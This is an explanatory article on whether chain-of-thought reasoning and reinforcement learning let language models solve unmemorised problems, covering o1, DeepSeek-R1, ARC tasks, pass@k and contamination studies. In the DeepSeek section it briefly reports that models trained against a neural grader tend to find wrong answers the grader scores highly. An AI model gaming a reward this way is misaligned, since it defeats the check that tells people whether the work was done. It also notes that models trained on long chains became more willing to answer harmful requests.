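# Does search or extended reasoning help language models on problems they cannot have memorised?

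## What the question asks and what would answer it

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). To continue the text, the surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. Developers first train these models on vast amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. A correct answer is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may have worked it out or the problem may already have been in its training data. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of test problems, or close variants of them, in a model's training data.

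In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of its models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Its scores on mathematics and programming tests were far above those of earlier models, which renewed the question of how much models rely on memorisation. The extra reasoning may let a model solve problems it cannot have memorised, or it may only help the model retrieve more of what it stored during training.

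People who argue about this question often conflate several claims. Higher scores on tests that block recall don't by themselves show that reasoning caused the improvement, because newer models also differ from older ones in size, data and tuning. Even if reasoning did cause it, the model may be following a memorised reasoning routine, which would be a subtler kind of recall.

### Standard models and reasoning models

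A standard model answers at once or after a short explanation. It spends roughly the same computation on each token, however hard the question is. It has only one pass through the network to compute the product of two long numbers if it must give the answer as its next token. Writing out the partial products first gives it another pass for each token and lets it use those earlier results, which are now part of its input.

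Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, named this intermediate text a chain of thought and defined it as "a series of intermediate reasoning steps". They got standard models to produce it by prompting alone. With eight worked examples in the prompt, Google's PaLM 540B achieved the best accuracy reported at the time on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

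A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before its answer. The training is mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" prompts that users had been trying for two years. That is a fair description of o1's visible behaviour, but its training was new.

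OpenAI published little about that training. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy on AIME, a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, rose with more reinforcement learning and with more test-time compute, meaning the computation spent on one problem after training. Both charts put compute on a logarithmic scale, so each further step in accuracy required multiplying the computation. According to OpenAI, o1 had learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when one failed.

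The announcement leaves out the base model, the training problems and the exact source of the reward. OpenAI also hid the raw chains of thought from users, showing them a summary written by the model instead, and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

Outsiders therefore had to infer the mechanism. *o1 a technical primer*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, set out four hypotheses, and its commenters disagreed about how much could be inferred from the announcement. One warned that its purpose was marketing, and that a phrase such as "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" might loosely fit every model since GPT-2. Another replied with OpenAI's sample chains of thought, in which o1 proposes one reading of a cipher after another, many of them opening with "Alternatively". The samples show o1 trying and dropping approaches, but OpenAI chose them, so they don't show how often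 this happens or how often it helps.

### What counts as search

The word "search" covers procedures that differ a good deal in what they show about a model. In the loosest sense, it means backtracking within one chain of thought, where the model writes down an approach, abandons it and writes down another, with no outside program supervising. *o1 a technical primer* calls this implicit search and argues that reinforcement learning made o1 better at it.

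A different procedure draws many chains for the same problem and chooses among their answers, either by majority vote or with a verifier. A verifier judges each candidate answer and can be a program, the worked examples of the task, or another model. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of AIME problems with a single chain, 83% with a majority vote among 64 chains, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 chains. The 93% therefore includes the gain from selection as well as what the model achieved by reasoning.

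Selection mattered in programming too. OpenAI gave the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics to a version of o1 with further programming training. It sampled many programs for each problem and submitted the 50 that looked best on test cases and a learned score. These submissions earned 213 points, while 50 picked at random would have earned 156 on average.

In the strict sense, search is an explicit procedure outside the model's text that decides which partial solutions to extend. Beam search generates several continuations, keeps those a scorer rates highest, and repeats. Monte Carlo tree search, made famous by DeepMind's board-game program AlphaZero, follows a line of continuations to its end. It then passes the result back to the earlier branching points, so that later attempts favour branches that turned out well.

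Outsiders can only infer whether o1 did anything of this kind when answering users. According to the primer, the leading theory was that it did not, and that OpenAI deployed a single model that wrote a single chain, without a separate verifier. If so, o1's single-chain results are evidence about trained reasoning but don't show what tree search would add.

### What a model can have memorised

The simplest form of memorisation is storing the answer. A model trained on an exam and its answer key can give the right answer with no working, or with working that had no effect on the answer.

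A model can also have memorised the method. A student who has done two hundred problems about counting paths through a grid will solve the next one without a new idea, and changing the numbers will not reveal that the method was memorised. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the ARC tests, described such methods as reasoning templates in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), and expected o1 to do well where a known template fits.

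Wide knowledge of the domain is the hardest factor to exclude. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, argue that reasoning models' performance depends on how well their training covers a field. Models can then show a kind of overfitting to a benchmark even if every test problem stays secret, because the public practice problems are similar enough to the secret ones. They concede that they cannot measure how large this effect is. They also claim that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in the same way, but they assert this more than they demonstrate it.

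A memorisation-resistant benchmark is a test designed so that stored answers, and ideally stored methods, are not enough to pass it. Test designers have five main defences, most of which work only against stored answers.

| Defence | Stored answer | Stored method | Wide domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished problems | Blocked while secrecy holds | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Problems newer than the model | Blocked, unless a problem repeats an older one | Not blocked | Not blocked |
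| Problems generated by a program | Blocked if the range of instances is large | Not blocked | Not blocked |
| Known problems in disguise | Blocked if the disguise hides or changes the answer | Blocked only where the change defeats the usual method | Not blocked |
| Tasks each with its own rule | Blocked if the tasks are also unpublished | Largely blocked, by design | Weakened, since the format can become familiar |

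A private test set becomes less secret with use. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions on the same 100 private tasks gave out about 10,000 scores, each of which revealed a little about the hidden tasks. Testing a commercial model also requires sending the problems to the company's servers. ARC Prize keeps a separate semi-private set for this purpose, which is unpublished but could leak because it is sent to those servers.

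Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) identifies a weakness in generated problems. If a tester can produce new instances at will, so can a developer, who can then get a high score by training the system on unlimited examples. Chollet wanted test tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developer. His example of a system whose developer knew the task in advance was ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric analogies like those in intelligence tests. He argued that in such cases the programmer has solved the abstract form of the problem and the machine carries out the solution.

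Generated puzzles are still useful because a tester can make them gradually harder and see where a model fails. Success on them shows that the model did not recall a stored answer, but the model may still have used a method it practised in training.

### An ARC task

Chollet's own attempt at a test that practice could not buy was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. It rests on his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In outline, Chollet has each task contribute the expected value of

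(skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

to a system's intelligence. Priors are what the system starts with, and experience is what it has been exposed to since. The same skill counts for less when more preparation lies behind it. ARC tries to keep the denominator small and similar for everyone: the tasks assume only notions that young children have, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and each supplies just a handful of examples.

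A task shows some pairs of grids, an input and an output, in which each cell holds one of ten colours, written as the digits 0 to 9. One hidden rule turns every input into its output. The solver must find the rule and build the output for a new input from nothing, including its height and width. An invented task, smaller than most real ones, looks like this, with a dot for each blank cell (a 0):

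```
Demonstration 1     Demonstration 2     Test
···     ···         ···     ···         ···
2··  →  222         ···     ···         ···  →  ?
···     ···         ··3  →  333         ···
···     ···         ···     ···         ·4·
```

Most people would say that the coloured cell fills its row, and would answer with three blank rows above a row of 4s. But both demonstrations fit another rule equally well, in which the colour runs from the edge it touches to the opposite edge. Under that rule, the 4 on the bottom edge would fill the middle column. A third demonstration, with the coloured cell away from every edge, could show which rule is right, and real tasks typically have three demonstrations.

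The solver gets two attempts to allow for any remaining ambiguity. The scoring rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* requires exactly two predicted outputs per test grid and gives credit only if at least one is correct in every cell. Chollet's original 2019 rules allowed three attempts.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but uses more complex rules. Several rules may interact in one task, or each step may depend on the result of the one before. A rule may also depend on context. In the invented task, for example, red cells might fill their row and blue cells their column. To check that each task had its own rule, reviewers compared the candidate tasks and flagged any two that a single program would probably solve.

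At least two members of the public solved each task in the final test sets. Chollet and colleagues report an average completion time of 2.7 minutes, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the next test in the series, gives about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task.

Computing power alone could earn part of the score on ARC-AGI-1, a weakness unrelated to memorisation. When ARC Prize pooled all entries to the 2020 competition, it found that 49% of the private tasks had been solved by at least one team, mostly by brute-force search through short programs.

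A correct grid also leaves some doubt about what the solver found. Reasoning models have nearly saturated ARC-AGI-1, and *PotARCin* (2026) asks whether a model that outputs the correct grid has acquired the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related applications.

### Fetching and recombining

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) gives Chollet's hypothesis about why standard models did so badly on these tasks through years of growth in size. It was published after o3, the successor to o1, had scored far above every earlier model. Chollet describes a standard model as a store of millions of small programs absorbed from human writing. The model fetches the program that best fits the prompt and applies it to the input. In his account, this "memorize, fetch, apply" process can reach any level of skill at a familiar kind of task, but it fails when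 no stored program fits.

A new task also requires the ability to combine stored pieces into a new program. For the grids above, the pieces might be "find the coloured cell", "take its row" and "paint a line". Each is common, but a solver has to put them together on the spot. Chollet claims that a chain of thought can be such a program, written in ordinary language at test time, and that the o-series models added this ability.

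He also guessed that o3 uses an evaluator model to guide its search among possible chains of thought, somewhat as AlphaZero searches among moves, but he called this speculation. The guess conflicts with the theory that o1 ran without a verifier. The main hypothesis does not depend on the guess, because a single chain that backtracks could also do the recombining.

Three months earlier, ARC Prize had been less impressed by o1, describing it as a shift from "memorize the answers" to "memorize the reasoning". It argued that OpenAI had added a large amount of reasoning text to the training data, and that o1 did well when the steps of a problem resembled steps in that text. This explained why o1 excelled at olympiad mathematics, yet on ARC its preview version did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a standard model from Anthropic, and took about ten times as long. In the same note, ARC Prize granted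 that chains of thought let a model combine learned components and so adapt to novelty, which is most of the position Chollet later took.

The two readings differ mainly over the size of the stored pieces, since every solver, including a person, recombines something. A model that recombines whole solutions to types of problem has memorised reasoning. If the pieces are steps as small as "take its row", it is hard to see what more reasoning could require. Tests are therefore informative when their problems cannot be solved with large stored pieces.

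By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had settled on a view between the two. They credit reasoning models with "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning some ability to solve problems they were not prepared for, but they think this ability works only on problems close to what the model already knows.

### What a fair comparison needs

To show that reasoning causes a gain, a tester should hold the base model fixed and vary the reasoning. OpenAI's launch figures do not do this, because they compare o1, mostly at its maximal test-time compute, with GPT-4o, and the announcement does not establish that the two models share a base. Comparing a standard model with a reasoning model trained from it comes closer. So does running one reasoning model with and without extended reasoning, although a model trained to reason at length may answer unusually badly without it, which would inflate the apparent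 gain.

The comparison must also state how much compute each system used. ARC Prize argued that a single score is no longer meaningful once a system can vary how much compute it uses on a problem. Its run of o1-preview on 400 public tasks took 70 hours, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o. ARC Prize gave every model the same prompt, which removed one other difference between the runs.

Dollar cost is a poor measure of how much computation a model uses, because estimates differ widely. ARC Prize tested the preview of o3 with 6 samples per task and with 1,024, and its revised table lists costs of $26 and $4,560 per task. Chollet and colleagues estimated $200 and $20,000 for the same two settings. The token counts are more reliable, at about 335,000 and 57 million per task. Ideally, the standard model gets an equal budget to generate many answers and take a vote among them. Otherwise, the test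 may only show that more attempts produce more correct answers.

Finally, the test must be new to both the model and its developer. OpenAI had used 75% of the public ARC training tasks to train the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested. The rules allowed this because those tasks exist for practice. But ARC Prize had not yet tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training contributed to the jump in score.

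Few published results meet all of these conditions, but together they suggest that the answer is yes. Reasoning models solve more problems whose answers they cannot have stored than standard models do. More computation usually increases the gain, but each further improvement takes much more computation than the last. It is unclear how far this extends beyond fields that the training data cover well and in which attempts can be checked.

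## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

OpenAI kept o1's training method secret, so the best public account of how to make a reasoning model comes from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Its R1, released in January 2025, was the first model with downloadable weights to match o1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained R1 and an experimental forerunner, R1-Zero. Both started from a base model, which is trained only to predict text. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, so R1-Zero shows what reinforcement learning adds with little other training involved.

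### One training step

Each training step starts with 32 questions whose answers a program can check. The model writes 16 answers to each, picking tokens with enough randomness that the answers differ. The program compares the final answer to a maths question with a reference answer, and runs the code submitted for a programming question on test cases. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The model earns a second reward, weighted equally, for putting its reasoning between the required markers. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

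This scheme does not grade the reasoning itself. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to grade answers, because over long training a model tends to find wrong answers that such a network scores highly. They also left out mathematical proofs, which are hard to check automatically.

The method then compares each answer with the others in its group. If the G answers to a question earn rewards r_1 to r_G, answer i gets the "advantage"

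```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct. Leaving the format reward aside, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each of them would have got only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore counts for more than a common one.

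If the answers are all wrong or all right, every reward equals the mean and the correctness reward gives the model nothing to learn from. The model therefore can't learn how to solve a problem from 16 attempts that all fail.

Finally, the training procedure adjusts the network so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. It limits these changes in two ways. It stops rewarding a change in an answer's probability once that probability has moved too far from its old value in a single update. It also penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the current model every 400 steps. Because the whole answer shares one advantage, if an answer with a positive advantage contains a mistake and its correction, training reinforces both.

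DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per problem, and reached 86.7% with majority voting. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. It began to re-examine its steps and try alternatives, though it was given no worked examples of this behaviour during the reinforcement learning. At one point in training, its use of the word "wait" jumped.

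This comparison holds the base model fixed, but it is weaker evidence against recall, because the AIME 2024 problems had been public for most of the year when DeepSeek released the base model in December. Guo and colleagues also say that the base model's training text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and that some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. They think this exposure to reasoning let the base model produce plausible candidate solutions, and that reinforcement learning could then find and strengthen the good ones.

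R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first trained the base model on a few thousand cleaned-up chains of thought, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on examples. After the first step, the model scored 59.0% on AIME 2024, well below R1-Zero. The next round of reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. The extra stages mostly made R1 a better assistant, and its final score on this exam was about two points higher than R1-Zero's.

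The training questions included 26,000 from mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 from the sciences and 15,000 logic problems. Programs generated some of the logic problems, including ciphers and puzzles about who lives in which house. Researchers use the same kinds of puzzle to test whether models reason, so a model like R1 has already trained on some of the kinds of problem in those tests.

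### Counting what a model could already do

Single-answer accuracy can rise because the model solves problems it could not solve before, or because it reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. Researchers distinguish these cases using pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. When k = 1, this is single-answer accuracy. When k is in the hundreds, it shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

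Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones and compute

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score on a test is the average over its problems.

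Reinforcement learning can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the range of problems it can solve. In a hypothetical test of two problems, the base model solves the easier one in 20 of 100 attempts and the harder one in 2 of 100. After training, it solves the easier one in 90 of 100 attempts and the harder one in none.

| k | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
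| 10 | 55% | 50% |
| 50 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

Someone who asks once is four times as likely to get a correct answer from the trained model as from the base model, but the trained model can no longer solve one of the problems that the base model could. If training had left the success rate on the harder problem at 2 in 100, both models would have reached 100% at k = 100, and training would have made the model more reliable without enabling it to solve any new problems.

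### Evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made this comparison on real models. Most were Qwen2.5 models, an open family from the Chinese company Alibaba, with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and one was Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The team compared each base model with a version that others had trained by reinforcement learning, using the same prompt for both and drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem. On six sets of maths problems, the trained version did better with one answer per problem (k = 1), but the base model overtook it when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set, Minerva, the 32B base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. The pattern was the same for programming problems and problems with diagrams.

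The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Nearly all the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy on the training problems rose another 16 points, but accuracy on new problems rose only 3, and pass@256 fell. By then the model seems to have been fitting the training problems more than learning to solve problems in general.

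It is less certain that reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve than that it improves accuracy. When the team compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ended between 67.0% and 69.7%, close to the base model's 69.1%. On MATH500, an easier set, all six finished slightly above the base model. At least for short training, these results support the claim that reinforcement learning does not widen the range more than the claim that it narrows it.

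A model given a thousand attempts at an AIME problem can guess the right answer by luck, because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6.

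Their standard was not especially strict. One base-model answer that they print as correct is to a problem about which of four things a town's 900 residents own. The model sets up the right equation but adds the four ownership figures to 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then subtracts 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel to give the right answer, 73. A reader could reasonably call this either a valid approach or a lucky result.

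Programming gives firmer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues list results for a block of about 50 programming problems. The starting model solved 23 of them and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. On AIME 2024, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

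Yue and colleagues explain the pattern by how training finds its examples. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, started from random play and could discover strategies nobody had taught it. A language model cannot start from random text in the same way, because there are far too many possible texts. It gets rewards only because its base model already writes sensible attempts, and attempts far from what the base model would write are nearly always wrong, so training strengthens the kinds of attempts the base model already makes.

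They found that distillation, which trains a small model on chains of thought written by a stronger one, did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A 7B Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 beat its base model at every k they plotted. This shows that pass@k can detect new ability, though the distilled model had help from a much larger teacher.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, reach a similar conclusion by tracking which verified solutions a model keeps, gains and loses in training. They find that current training can make a model more reliable at producing correct solutions it could already find, while it loses access to others. In some trained models, the choice of each token became less predictable on average but the final answers became more alike, so more varied wording does not necessarily mean a wider search for solutions.

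How much this weakens the case for reasoning models depends on what counts as a base model being able to solve a problem. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce a correct solution to anything, but reply that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic number. Even so, a base model that succeeds once in 500 attempts is of little use unless something can recognise the correct answer. Raising that rate to one in two is a real gain, even if the base model could already produce the solution, and the trained model will still score higher on a test that blocks recall of answers.

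### Contaminated tests and faulty rewards

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models on public maths tests, where recall is a serious problem. In 2025 several teams reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on such tests even when they were rewarded at random or for wrong answers. Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, so it was unclear what the models could have learned from them. The same methods rarely helped Llama models.

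*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the puzzle to contamination. The researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half of the problems, and it gave the correct final answer about as often, although it had not seen the whole question. Llama 3.1 8B did each of these for fewer than one problem in twenty. Qwen could not fill in the missing text for problems newer than Qwen2.5.

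A model that has memorised a test's answers can improve its score without a useful reward, because almost any training that makes it favour its most likely output can lead it to produce those answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes this improvement to memorisation shortcuts that the training activates.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* used a program to generate long arithmetic expressions from random numbers, so no training text could contain the answers. Only rewards for correct answers produced steady improvement, and they raised the model's performance above the base model's. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

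The clean experiment gives reinforcement learning some limited support, since the model learned something from accurate feedback that it could not learn from faulty feedback. Long arithmetic requires many accurate steps, but the method is in school textbooks, so the model may have become better at carrying out a procedure it had already stored.

Contamination also complicates the finding that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. If Qwen2.5 had memorised many MATH-500 problems, its 96.2% at pass@256 on that test partly measures memory, and a trained model could hardly exceed it. Contamination is less of a concern for the tests on Llama and on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, where Yue and colleagues also found that the base model overtook the trained one as the number of attempts grew.

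### Where new abilities have appeared

Other researchers report that reinforcement learning can, under the right conditions, extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. In ProRL, a 2025 project at Nvidia, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a broad mix of mathematics, programming, science and logic tasks. They reported that the trained model solved some kinds of problem on which the starting model had failed in every attempt. The starting model had been distilled from R1, so it had already learned many reasoning habits. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for curriculum training, in which the problems are given in a planned order.

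Invented facts allow a cleaner test, because no model can have seen them before. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) generated 20,000 short biographies of fictional people, linked by 39 relations such as "spouse" and "business partner". A 1.5B Qwen model learned half of the biographies in training and was given the other half only in its prompt. Some questions required facts from just one of these sources, and the hardest required both. For example, to name the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor, the model had to find the editor's name in the prompt and recall the partner and the occupation from training.

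Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given solutions, did poorly at teaching models to combine the two skills. A model trained directly on the combined questions scored 90% on familiar chains of relations but 18% on chains with a relation absent from its training questions. A model trained on the two skills separately scored 35% and 24% respectively. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the second model but barely improved the first. If a model lacked either skill before reinforcement learning, it did not generalise well.

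Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can build a new skill out of parts that the model has already mastered. The model with both separate skills already answered a quarter of the hardest questions before reinforcement learning began, so higher accuracy alone could reflect sharpening rather than a new skill. They base their conclusion on a pass@k analysis.

These findings are largely compatible. Yue and colleagues studied problems that the base model could sometimes solve in full, and reinforcement learning made it do so more often. Cheng and colleagues studied a case where the model had the parts of a solution but rarely combined them. Neither study shows a model acquiring a basic skill from rewards alone. Both bear on Chollet's question about the size of the stored pieces, because reinforcement learning seems to help a model assemble pieces, and to help more when the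 base model has not already assembled them.

Even a well-assembled skill can be fragile. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained a 7B Qwen model to work back from a function's output, a string of digits, to inputs that produce it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5. Given the output 31, the model must find two inputs that produce it, such as 31 and 86. The prompt included the function's code, and the tests used functions that did not appear in training.

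On new functions of the familiar kind, whose answers it cannot have memorised, the model scored about 90%. It mostly worked backwards through the code step by step. Accuracy stayed above 80% when the question asked for more solutions, but dropped to 6% on functions whose input and output differ in length. Although the model had the right method, it largely stopped deriving answers on these functions and guessed whole strings one after another, often until it ran out of tokens.

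The remedy was to add training functions with exactly one valid input for each output. These were no more similar to the test functions than the original ones, but deriving the answer worked more dependably on them. Training on the mixture nearly doubled the share of answers that used derivation and raised accuracy considerably on the unfamiliar functions. The methods a model learns from reinforcement learning thus depend on which ones work best on its training problems.

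In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found a similar gap between score and understanding in models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters that learned noughts and crosses. After reinforcement learning, the models chose the best move in 27% to 76% of positions, depending on the set-up, compared with at most 8% for untrained models using the same answer format. But the strongest model's score fell from 73% to 44% when the board was drawn in text instead of described in words. The models picked corresponding moves for a position and its rotation or mirror image only a little more than half the time. Inside the networks, they found strong traces of whose turn it was and how far the game had gone, but weak traces of strategic ideas such as threats.

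### Reinforcement learning and learning from examples

If reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model can already do, supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good solutions, might work as well. Chu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that supervised fine-tuning leads models to memorise, while reinforcement learning helps them generalise. This claim is widely repeated, but work from 2026 supports only part of it and revises the rest.

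Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared fine-tuning on solutions with reinforcement learning, using the same base models and data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the two methods gave similar results in mathematics, with fine-tuning scoring 69.2% on MATH500 and reinforcement learning 71.4%. The results differed much more on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The base model scored 77.6%, compared with 76.1% after reinforcement learning and 30.1% after fine-tuning.

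In this case reinforcement learning preserved an ability more than it spread a new one. Shi and colleagues also looked at the networks' internal activity and found that fine-tuning quickly introduced many specialised features, while reinforcement learning made smaller, more gradual changes to the base model's features. They identified a small group of features that were more active when the trained model succeeded and the base model failed. Switching these off made the trained model worse on a range of tasks, and amplifying them made the base model better.

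Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that earlier studies often stopped fine-tuning too soon. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long, checked chains of thought from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but showed little or no gain elsewhere, as others had found. Over eight passes, its results on most tests outside mathematics dipped and then rose above the base model's. Its score rose from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 37.5% to 55.1% on programming problems.

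One of their comparisons separates the habit of reasoning from knowledge of the subject. They trained the same base model on chains of thought from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 14.7% to 41.7%. Training on real maths problems with short solutions raised it only to 17.0%. Countdown involves hardly any competition mathematics, so the model must have learned something more general, probably the practice of trying, checking and backing up. Weaker models gained much less. InternLM2.5-20B, for example, rose from 1.7% to 2.3%. Models trained on the long chains also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

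The amount of data also matters. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, point out that reinforcement learning uses many attempts at each problem, whereas fine-tuning usually uses one solution. In their experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement learning on maths problems raised the average score on twelve other kinds of task from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem did worse, but fine-tuning on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 including wrong ones, did equally well. Fine-tuning on a mixture of 90% attempts from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from a larger model did better still.

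This weakens the slogan, but reinforcement learning is still needed, because most of the best fine-tuning data came from a model that reinforcement learning had already improved. Some of the measured transfer may also be superficial. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2%, no better than guessing, and the reinforcement-trained model scored 45.7%. The base model probably failed to give its answers in the expected form, and learning to do so would account for part of the gain.

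Together, the studies suggest that practice in long reasoning carries over to new domains, whether the model gets it from rewards or from enough good examples. In practice, reinforcement learning disturbs the model's other abilities less than training on examples does, and it needs no teacher.

### From small open models to the largest ones

Nearly all of these experiments used open models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers can obtain these models before and after training, draw a thousand answers to each problem and control what the training contains. Outsiders can do none of this with o1 or its successors, so any claim about whether a commercial reasoning model does more than retrieve what its base model already contained is an extrapolation.

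Applying Yue and colleagues' findings to R1-Zero is a large extrapolation. R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Based on the published number of steps and answers per step, R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million answers during training, compared with about 460,000 in the longest run in Yue and colleagues' table. They leave open whether much longer training would eventually take a model beyond what its base model can do. They also suggest that richer interaction with an environment might help, since their models received only one verdict on each finished answer.

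A model's size also appears to affect what it learns from the same material. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, the stronger models picked up habits such as backtracking, while the weaker ones mainly learned to write more. Findings from the smallest models, such as the noughts and crosses players, may be weak evidence about a model hundreds of times larger.

Some of the results should hold for models of any size. Even in a large model, a question that every attempt gets wrong gives this kind of training no signal about correctness, though a stronger base model will face fewer such questions. Useless training can also look effective if the model has memorised leaked test problems. Guo and colleagues report R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME with one answer and with a majority vote, but neither figure shows how many of those problems the base model would have solved in a few hundred attempts.

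## One long chain of reasoning compared with a direct answer

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards produces models that write a long chain of thought before they answer. The simplest test of whether this helps on unfamiliar problems is to compare one such chain with one direct answer. ARC's grid tasks suit this comparison because each has its own rule and comes with examples that a solver can use to test a guess.

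### What a chain can do that a direct answer cannot

In the invented ARC task above, a coloured cell fills its row. The first demonstration suggests a simpler rule, that the colour spreads to the right, because the 2 is on the left edge and the cells to its right become 2s. A reasoning model can write this guess down and test it on the second demonstration. There the 3 is in the last column, so the guess predicts the row 0 0 3, but the demonstration has 3 3 3. The model can then propose that the colour spreads both ways, confirm that this fits both demonstrations and apply it to the test grid. The 4 in that grid is in the middle of its row, so the first rule would have given 0 4 4 and the new one gives 4 4 4.

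A model that answers directly must start writing the output grid immediately. Under both of these rules, the grid begins with three rows of zeros. The next cell is 0 if the colour spreads right and 4 if it spreads both ways, and the model must choose before it has written anything about the rule. It can't change that cell later, and one wrong cell fails the attempt.

The network's fixed depth limits what it can work out in a direct answer. Each token passes through a set number of layers, and a step that needs the result of an earlier step has to happen in a later layer. Proposing a rule, applying it to two grids, comparing the results and revising the rule takes many steps that each depend on the one before. If there are more of these steps than the layers can carry out, a single pass cannot complete them. With a chain of thought, the model writes down an intermediate result and the next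 pass starts from it. A network of 60 layers that writes 7,000 tokens can in principle perform up to 420,000 layers of computation in sequence.

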